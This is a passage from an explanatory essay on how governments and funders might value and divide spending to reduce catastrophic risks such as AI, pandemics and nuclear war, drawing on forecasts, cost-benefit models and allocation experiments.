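where p is the probability of the catastrophe, D is the number of people it would kill, f is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes and V is the value of a statistical life. The last term discounts the benefit at an annual rate r for the t years until the deaths would have happened. If the measure costs less than this, it passes the test.

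Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce a small risk of death, not from what anyone would accept in return for dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies discount later benefits because people prefer to have them sooner and because the money could earn a return elsewhere. Official US guidance has used rates of 3% and 7%.

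### What a hundredth of the risk is worth

Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If it killed a tenth of the population, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, about 37.5 million of the 375 million Americans expected by then would die. Multiplying by 0.73% gives about 274,000 expected American deaths. Reducing the risk by a hundredth would prevent about 2,740 of those expected deaths, a benefit of $19.2 billion if each is valued at $7 million. Discounted at 3% a year from 2050 back to 2022, the benefit is worth $8.4 billion.

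The reduction is tiny, from 0.73% to about 0.723%. The $8.4 billion is the most that the United States should have paid for it in 2022, or about $450 million a year if it had spread the cost evenly until 2050. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone could have bought the reduction at that price. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result.

| Input changed | Value of the measure |
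|---|---|
| None | $8.4 billion |
| Probability of 5%, the AI experts' median | $57 billion |
| Half of Americans die instead of a tenth | $42 billion |
| The measure removes a tenth of the risk | $84 billion |
| $11.8 million per life | $14 billion |
| Discount rate of 7% | $2.9 billion |
| Deaths worldwide, all at $7 million | $217 billion |

Using the main official value of a life instead of the lowest raises the result by less than a factor of two, while using the experts' probability instead of the superforecasters' raises it almost sevenfold. The death toll matters about as much, and the forecast gives only a minimum for it. The programme's effect could matter more than any of these, because it might remove a tenth of the risk or none of it, and XPT's headline forecasts contain no information about that. The worldwide figure is only illustrative, since people in poorer countries can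 pay much less for safety than Americans.

This calculation also treats timing too crudely, because it dates every death to the last year of the forecast. With the same method and the superforecasters' 2.13% risk by 2100, a hundredth of the risk is worth only $5.9 billion, even though the risk by 2100 includes all of the risk by 2050. Deaths that were dated to 2050 are now dated to 2100, and the extra 50 years of discounting remove more than three quarters of their value. An analyst could avoid this by asking forecasters about each decade separately and discounting each decade's deaths by the right number of years.

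### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to people who might live in the future. Many other arguments for preventing extinction appeal to the enormous number of those people. Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than XPT's. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) gives a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

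They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Well over 90% of the itemised total would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI.

They assume the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in one falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then suppose the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At the 7% discount rate, the benefit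 is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and their share is worth $517 billion.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. If the reduction is 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

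The 1.85% baseline affects this calculation only indirectly, by making the 0.1-point reduction plausible, because the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the programme would have to remove all of it. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim clearer but isn't evidence for it. To cover its cost, the programme needs to remove 0.062 points on their cautious inputs, which leaves little room for error, and only 0.025 points on the favourable ones.

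A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while parts of it fail, and a government should stop spending when another dollar buys less than a dollar of benefit. Shulman and Thornley recognise that one measure can make another less useful. In one of their examples, safer laboratory research and a pathogen-detection network would each cut a 1% risk to 0.5% if introduced alone. If the network already exists, safer research removes only another 0.25 percentage points. The justified budget might therefore be well below $400 billion, even if the average dollar in the programme is worth spending.

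The result also depends on which country pays. A country with a fifth of America's population would get only $129 billion in benefits from the same programme, even if it valued each life at $7 million. It should not pay $400 billion alone, but it might join an agreement to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that such agreements could justify measures too expensive for even the United States to fund by itself.

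They leave out future generations partly to keep spending within limits that voters would accept. They argue that a government that treated the loss of those generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would impose heavy taxes and cut medical care to reduce extinction risk very slightly. They would still let a government fund projects that mainly help people in the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

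### Jones's estimate for AI

Shulman and Thornley test whether one programme is worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones asks how large the budget should be. He was struck that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

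His model has a typical person choose between consuming income and spending it on safety, with a single danger of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. If the person spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the optimal budgets he reports.

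| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the total risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the total risk | 20.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

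More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimal share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk. If spending is too ineffective, the optimal share is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP. The optimal budget was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

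These budgets seem much too large for the model's own inputs. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total, and eliminate two thirds of the removable risk. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the benefit is 0.4 of a year's GDP, about a quarter of the cost. His equation for the optimal budget appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the optimal baseline budget is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their average budget is also too high.

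Jones's recommendation could still be right. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he says that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk, which is more than $310 billion a year, or about $860 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, a year of this spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points. That is about two and a half times the reduction assumed in the baseline, which is about 0.0035 points.

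Nobody has measured how much risk this spending would remove. Jones has to guess what spending a year's GDP on safety would achieve, because no one has ever spent that much on it. Shulman and Thornley assume that their programme would remove more than twenty times as much risk per dollar as Jones's baseline, though it covers three hazards and may include cheaper opportunities. Better forecasts of extinction would not settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

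### Whether huge stakes give guesses too much power

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculations with finite stakes, because they think no sound method supports the probabilities used. When billions of lives are at risk, even a 1% probability seems to justify spending orders of magnitude more and considering drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

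Ordinary cost-benefit analysis answers the part of the objection about tiny probabilities. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is then worth $2.3 million, which would take up little of a national budget. A measure's value is proportional to the risk it removes, so only very cheap measures are worth funding against a very speculative danger.

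But finite stakes don't make a 1% forecast better supported. If the true probability is 0.01%, the calculated benefit of removing a given fraction of the risk is a hundred times too large. One way to avoid this problem is to look for measures that are worth their cost without relying on the disputed forecast. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. The size of the reduction is still a judgment, but the 1% baseline comes from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for this kind of policy, which helps even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The same case is harder to make for measures against loss of control over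 AI, which has no such record.

An assessment of a ban on AI development would also need to count what people would lose by it. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers how large a one-time risk of human extinction people would accept in return for much faster economic growth. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, they would accept a 33% risk. If it loses value faster, they would accept 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain little from more goods and would rather live longer. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%. The high value of life that makes a catastrophe so bad also makes medical progress valuable, so large stakes do not automatically favour a ban. These percentages reflect only people's interest in their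 own lives, and anyone who also values humanity's survival for its own sake would accept less risk.

### Whether the price of a small risk fits mass death

The value of a statistical life is estimated from the wages of workers who each face a small risk of death, often around 1 in 10,000. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* calls this value "highly imperfect" for larger risks, since people would pay much more than it implies to avoid certain death. But a person who earns $86,000 a year cannot pay $10 million to stay alive, and the $2.3 quadrillion value of all American lives is about 75 times the country's annual GDP. Multiplying the standard value by a large risk could therefore give a figure that is too low or too high.

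The problem is less serious for small reductions. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is larger, but not vastly larger, than the changes in most wage studies. At $7 million a life, the reduction is worth $3,850 per person before discounting, and many households could pay that over a decade. Eliminating a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than an average year's income. An analysis of spending on that scale has to account for the growing hardship as people give up more consumption, as Jones's model does.

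Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert deaths into the loss of consumption that would reduce welfare by the same amount. They find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics also damage the economy. The method uses the value of a statistical life, so it does not independently support that value. The results suggest that estimates of what people would give up can still be large when mass death is modeled more carefully.

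It is also unclear whether 1,000 deaths in one disaster should count for more than 1,000 separate deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. The standard calculation treats all three as equal because each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the one that could kill 200 million first.

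When researchers put such choices to people, most do not share Sunstein's preference. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 favour accepting the chance of a larger disaster, three favour avoiding it and three are mixed. The wording can reverse the answer. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 78% chose a gamble over 400 certain deaths out of 600 people, but 72% rejected the same gamble when the options described lives saved. Most of the studies concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to how people would value the loss of a tenth of humanity. But they give no clear reason to add a premium for deaths that happen together.

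There may be other reasons for a higher value. Shulman and Thornley note that official bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered disease. The standard calculation also leaves out the harm that the collapse of institutions would do to survivors. Adding these harms would raise the benefit of prevention by an amount that depends on how bad life after the catastrophe would be.

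### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction can make prevention less important, although people who count future generations often assume the opposite. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, but almost a thousand at 0.1%.

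Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If a century is worth v, survival is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of later ones. The measure is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing one percentage point, however, is worth 0.05 of a century at a 20% risk and 0.5 at a 2% risk. The percentage point is worth less when the continuing risk is high because humanity will then probably not last long anyway.

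Growth strengthens the effect. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century and five centuries when it is 2%. A pessimist can make a stronger case for reducing the risk by assuming that the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value falls to three centuries.

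Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die and may do better to enjoy the time left. He doubts that humanity's danger will be short, because future technologies may be even more dangerous than today's. Settling Mars would protect some people from an asteroid, but probably not from a superintelligent machine or a pathogen that settlers could carry with them. He does not address the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger by managing other risks. This omission is important for anyone who expects such AI soon, and it leaves the length of the dangerous period very uncertain.

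His argument therefore seriously challenges claims that preventing extinction has astronomical value because of the distant future. It has much less force against a budget based on benefits to people alive today, and *High risk, low reward* concedes that it does little to challenge measures that those benefits alone would justify. Even a constant extinction risk of 20% per century would shorten the expected remaining life of someone with 40 years left by only about 4%. The $517 billion benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculate for Americans already alive would fall by a similar proportion and still exceed the programme's cost.

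## Dividing one budget among several risks

Several programmes may pass a cost-benefit test when a funder can afford only one. Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget among several threats to humanity's survival, then ran experiments to see how close people come to it.

In their model, each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and an addressability, a, which is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. If the risk gets a share v of the budget, the chance of surviving it becomes s + a·v. Humanity has to escape every risk, so with three independent risks the chance of surviving them all is

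(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

The best division makes this product as large as possible.

Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe multiply, an extra percentage point is worth more where survival is less likely. In one of the paper's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% more than doubles it and gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% only doubles it and gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

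### Which risk gets the next dollar

Spending a little more on one risk raises the product by a percentage proportional to a/(s + a·v). The next dollar should therefore go to the risk for which this ratio is highest, which is the one with the lowest s/a + v. Before any spending, this sum is s/a, which Elga and colleagues call the risk's "complacency". It is low when survival is doubtful or money is effective. The table applies the rule to three risks and a budget of 1.

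| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance of survival, s | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Addressability, a | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| s/a | 1.25 | 2 | 18 |
| Best share of the budget, v | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chance of survival after spending | 0.85 | 0.6375 | 0.9 |

Risk A has the lowest ratio, so the funder spends on A first. Once A has received 0.75 of the budget, its value of s/a + v has risen from 1.25 to 2, the same as B's. The funder then divides the remaining 0.25 equally between A and B to keep their values equal. C gets nothing because its ratio of 18 is far above the value A and B reach when the budget runs out.

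Without any spending, humanity has a 27% chance of surviving all three risks. The best division of the budget raises this to 48.8%, putting everything on A to 48.6%, and an equal split to 40.6%. In this example, picking the right top priority matters much more than getting the exact shares right.

### When the risks are small

These catastrophes are far likelier than the ones in the median forecasts. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter calculated that humanity would have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving the three disasters in the paper's illustration, and argued that the baseline hardly matters for realistic risks. Elga largely agreed. If the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, reducing the first risk by a small fixed amount improves the overall chance of survival by 10% more than reducing the second by the same amount. If the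 90% were 80%, the improvement would be about 24% larger.

The superforecasters' median forecasts in the XPT were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. At those levels, cutting the nuclear risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would do only about 2% more good than cutting the AI risk by the same amount. Nobody knows the effect of spending anywhere near that precisely, so with risks this small, the ranking depends almost entirely on a.

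A programme still cannot remove more risk than is forecast. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, so even a perfect programme could remove only 0.074 percentage points. A programme that removed a fifth of their 0.38% risk of extinction from AI would remove slightly more, 0.076 points.

How much the forecast matters otherwise depends on how the funder estimates a. Suppose a single laboratory has a 0.01% chance of releasing a pathogen that causes a catastrophe. Closing it removes about 0.01 percentage points of risk, whether the total risk from pandemics is 1% or 5%. But a vaccine programme that would stop a tenth of all such pandemics removes 0.1 points from a 1% risk and 0.5 points from a 5% risk. When money removes a fixed fraction f of a risk, the reduction a is f × (1 − s). Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI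 differ eightfold, so their estimates of the value of such a measure would differ eightfold too.

Jones's budget for AI is based on the assumption that money removes a fraction of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley assume that their programme removes a fixed 0.1 percentage points. A funder who compared the two and missed this difference could easily give the forecast too much weight in one case or too little in the other.

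Reductions in risk should also be compared as fractions when several defences protect against the same hazard. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive it. Extinction requires all three defences to fail. If they fail with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 1%, the risk of extinction is 0.02%. Improving prevention so that it fails 5% of the time halves this risk, and so does improving resilience so that it fails 0.5% of the time, although the first change is ten times as large in percentage points. *Defense in depth*, an online summary of the idea, says that halving the risk at any layer halves the total. An official who compared improvements in percentage points would therefore undervalue those to the defences that already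 work best.

### How people divided the money

For their first experiment, in November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 Americans online and kept the 783 who finished and passed a check that they were following the task. Participants imagined running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. In each of six problems they divided $100 million among three disasters, knowing each disaster's probability and how much the money would reduce it. The best answers to the full set of 120 problems ranged from concentrating the money on one risk to splitting it almost equally.

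Participants divided the money more evenly than they should have. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. The average was 1.03 for participants, equivalent to a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, and 0.83 for the best answers, equivalent to 68%, 22% and 10%. The comparison appears to use the participants' average allocation for each problem, which would exaggerate the evenness. If half of them put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though nobody chose that.

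Participants' second error was to pay too little attention to the baseline chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers, in which a risk gets more money when its addressability is high compared with the other risks and less when its chance of survival is high. The fitted weights were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for the chance of survival, compared with 2.98 and 3.63 when the same formula was fitted to the best answers. So participants responded to addressability about 80% as strongly as they should have, but to the chance of survival only about a quarter as strongly.

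For risks A, B and C, the formula fitted to participants gives a split of roughly 51%, 35% and 14%. That split would give a 45.1% chance of survival, about four percentage points higher than an equal split and four lower than the best split.

Participants might have neglected the baseline because the ratio is hard to work out. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same problems to new participants in two other forms. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw how many times higher the chance of avoiding a disaster would be if the whole budget were spent on it. Ranking the risks by this multiplier gives the same order as the rule. Neither version helped. The weight on the baseline fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, and the correlation between average and best allocations fell from 0.74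 to 0.52 in both. The multiplier seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

The paper reports no difference in average allocation between the three versions, but there could not have been one, because the three shares in every problem add up to 100% and so always average a third. The correlations between the versions, from 0.83 to 0.90, are better evidence that people divided the money in similar ways.

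Other research has found that people pay more attention to the biggest barrier to success. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner studied decisions in which success requires two independent events, and proposed that people judge an improvement by its effect on that barrier. Elga's participants, by contrast, gave the biggest barrier too little money. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Lewis and colleagues used a different task, in which people evaluated opportunities to improve one requirement or the other. But the results make it hard to predict which mistake an official would make.

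Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers a few complete budgets, each labelled with the overall risk it would leave. An official choosing between the equal split and the best split for A, B and C would then see 40.6% and 48.8% and would not need to compare the risks one by one. They did not test this, and say someone should repeat the experiments with policymakers.

Neglecting the baseline does little harm to a real budget when every risk is below 10% and the funder knows how many percentage points the money would take off each risk. Spreading the money too evenly is still a mistake in this model, because the best plan for very small risks is usually to spend everything on the most addressable one. But that conclusion assumes that each dollar achieves as much as the last, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most cases.

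### When each extra dollar does less

Suppose that spending m billion dollars on a hazard reduces its risk from p to p/(1 + m). The first billion halves the risk, but the second removes only a sixth of the original risk. A government has $4 billion to divide between two hazards that would do equal harm, one with a 4% risk and the other with a 1% risk.

| Spending on the 4% hazard | Spending on the 1% hazard | Total risk left |
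|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0 | 1.8% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 1.67% |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | 1.5% |

The last division is the best, because a little more money would then reduce either risk by the same amount. A budget of $1 billion or less should all go to the 4% hazard. As the budget grows, the best ratio falls towards two to one. These numbers are specific to this curve, but diminishing returns generally favour spreading a larger budget more widely. The experiments therefore don't show that a large foundation with grants in several fields is making a mistake.

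Diminishing returns can also limit the harm from a bad forecast. If the risk forecast at 4% was really 1%, the same as the other, the government should have spent $2 billion on each, which would have left a total risk of 0.67%. Its actual division leaves 0.75%. The error adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk because the hazard with the lower forecast still received the money that did the most good.

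Existing spending changes where the next dollar should go. Suppose other governments already spend $3 billion on the 4% hazard and nothing on the 1% hazard. Both risks are now 1%, so a forecaster who accounted for existing precautions would report the same probability for each. But another billion would reduce the neglected risk by 0.5 percentage points and the other by only 0.2.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, consider a small funder in a world where governments have already divided their money among hazards in the way that best serves their own aims. An extra dollar then does equal good by the governments' standards whichever hazard it is spent on, since otherwise they would have moved money from one hazard to another. A small funder who shares their aims has no reason to prefer any hazard, even if some are much more likely than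 others.

A funder whose aims differ from those of governments should favour the hazards whose harm governments underrate. In Alexandrie and Eden's example, governments count only people alive now, while the funder also counts future people. The funder then gets the most from preventing disasters that destroy a large share of all future life relative to the share of present life they destroy. For extinction this ratio is 1, because it destroys all of both. For a catastrophe that kills half the population, the ratio is far below 1 if numbers later recover, but 1 if they stay at half of what they would have been. The case for giving extinction special priority therefore depends partly on whether populations recover. Of the three models of birth rates in the paper, only the one in which natural resources limit the population clearly predicts recovery.

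It may be impossible to buy protection against only one level of severity. A critical summary of the chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* points out that preparing for pandemics makes mild epidemics, catastrophes and extinction all less likely. A funder should therefore compare measures by what each achieves at every level of severity. The assumption that governments already divide their budgets in the best way is also doubtful.

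### Sixteen hazards in Iowa

American spending on homeland security does not follow any strict method of minimising risk, according to *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025). Its model applies such a method to Iowa, covering 16 hazards, including floods, cyberattacks and human disease, and 52 projects from the state's emergency plan.

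The model multiplies the annual probability of each hazard by the harm it would do, counting each death as $11.6 million and each injury as $1.16 million. The harm also includes damage to property and crops, closed businesses and power cuts. Most of the probabilities come from past events. Iowa had nine severe winter storms in 44 years, for example, which gives an annual probability of about 20%. Each project reduces the probability or the harm by a fixed percentage. Two projects that each cut the harm from floods by 20% leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of it, so the second prevents less harm than the first. An algorithm searches for the affordable set of projects that leaves the smallest expected loss. The losses from different hazards add up, unlike the chances of survival in Elga's model, because a tornado does further harm to a state that has already had a flood.

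| Budget | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.62 billion |
| $1 million | $5.0 billion |
| $2 million | $4.6 billion |
| $10 million | $4.50 billion |
| $120 million, enough for every project | $4.46 billion |

The first $900,000 spent reduces the expected loss by more than $2,900 per dollar. Beyond $30 million, an extra dollar saves less than a dollar, so Akbari and MacKenzie conclude that Iowa should spend no more than that. That limit is probably too low for long-lasting projects, because the model compares a project's full cost with one year's losses, while a storm shelter may protect people for decades.

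The most impressive figure in the table, the $2.6 billion saving from the first $1 million, is also the least reliable. Human disease, which the model represents as a pandemic like Covid-19 with a 1% annual probability, accounts for all but $903 million of the initial $7.62 billion. Even if the first $1 million eliminated every other hazard, at least $1.7 billion of the saving would have to come from disease. Only four of the 52 projects apply to disease, and they are general measures such as awareness campaigns and training on how to reduce hazards. It is hard to believe that these would prevent such a large share of the deaths and illness in a pandemic.

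The saving depends on how effective the projects are assumed to be. The state plan gave each project a priority grade from A to D, and Akbari and MacKenzie converted the grades into percentage reductions in harm, a step they call arbitrary. An A project, for instance, is assumed to reduce harm by 20%, or by 10% if it is a general measure that covers all 16 hazards. When they tried three other conversions, 70–80% of the chosen projects stayed the same. This suggests that a state can choose most of its projects without knowing exactly how effective they are, if the grades put them in the right order. The comparison doesn't test whether that order is right, or whether an awareness campaign has any effect on a pandemic.

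### Projects large enough to make people poorer

Iowa could spend $30 million without noticeably changing what its residents can afford. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies larger projects, which would take a substantial share of a society's consumption. It shows that each project can pass a cost-benefit test on its own even when paying for all of them would be a mistake.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. It would be willing to give up to 40%, so preventing either one looks worthwhile. The table measures welfare as minus 1 divided by consumption, added up over the two dates, so losing a given amount of consumption hurts more when people are poorer.

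| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing exactly one catastrophe. After paying for the first project, people have less to live on and would give up at most a third of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

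Starting with the best project and adding others while they still help doesn't always produce the best combination either. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, preventing one large catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing each of two smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. The table shows the permanent rise in consumption that would be as good as each choice.

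| Catastrophes prevented | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| The large one only | 33% |
| The large one and one smaller one | 39% |
| All three | 37% |
| Both smaller ones | 41% |

A government that could afford only one project should choose the large one. But if it starts there and adds one project at a time, it will stop at 39% and miss the better pair. Martin and Pindyck know of no general shortcut, so a planner has to compare every possible combination (128 for seven catastrophes). The ordinary test can still rule out projects, because a project that costs more than it is worth on its own never belongs in the best set.

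Many small projects can cause the same difficulty as a few large ones. If society faces many minor catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, it should prevent only 17 of them. If people mind losses more as they become poorer, the number falls to nine or even six.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real hazards, using rough estimates of their probability, harm and cost. Under one assumption about how much people mind becoming poorer, society should prevent a major viral epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If people mind becoming poorer more strongly than that, society should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, each rejected project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Preventing all seven may be only slightly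 worse, however. Under the first assumption, their figures imply that the best five projects are worth about as much as a 28.5% rise in consumption, while all seven are worth 27.3%.

In this model, a second catastrophe makes it more valuable to prevent the first. In the simplest example, society would give up 40% of consumption to prevent one of two catastrophes, but only 33% if the other did not exist. People expect the other catastrophe to make them poorer, so they place more value on what they can save. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the opposite is true of extinction, where other risks make it less valuable to prevent any one of them. Eliminating a 10% risk of extinction adds ten points to humanity's chance of survival if there is no other danger, but only five if another risk has an even chance of killing everyone. A funder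 therefore needs to know whether the other hazards would leave survivors.

People would hardly notice the cost of most budgets that forecasts might influence. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme, spread over ten years, would take little more than 0.1% of American GDP a year, so the government could judge it without working out how much poorer it would make people. But Jones's baseline budget for AI is 15.8% of GDP, and a government that spent that much on one hazard would have to reconsider what it could afford to spend on all the others.

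## Asking forecasters about policies and spending

Every method of dividing a budget needs an estimate of what the money would achieve. Forecasters who have spent months thinking about a risk might be able to give one. In surveys before and after the tournament, XPT's organisers asked superforecasters and experts a related question, which was how they would divide resources among the risks. They divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers who could work well in many fields, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophes.

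Two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, giving 12 results. AI received the largest share in 11 of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. In both surveys, both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than of the $10,000 or the researchers' time.

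### Why superforecasters put AI first

The experts' preference matches their forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the experts' median forecasts for nuclear weapons by 2100 were 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction, well below the 12% and 3% that AI experts gave for AI. The superforecasters' preference is harder to explain, because they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but still gave AI the largest share of the extra money.

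The institute suggests that the forecasters saw AI risk as underfunded. The difference in spending could easily outweigh the difference in the forecasts. American spending on nuclear threats was more than 100 times Ord's estimate of global spending on AI risk. If the fraction of a risk that an extra dollar removes is inversely proportional to what others already spend, the spending gap favours AI by a factor of more than 100, while the forecasts favour nuclear weapons by a factor of less than two.

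Neglect would also explain why AI's share was smaller in the world where nobody has spent anything. But it can't fully explain this, because before the tournament superforecasters gave AI the largest share in that world too. The questions are also hard to compare because $50 billion is five million times as much as $10,000. Diminishing returns favour spreading a larger budget more widely, so AI's share might have fallen even if nobody had considered existing spending.

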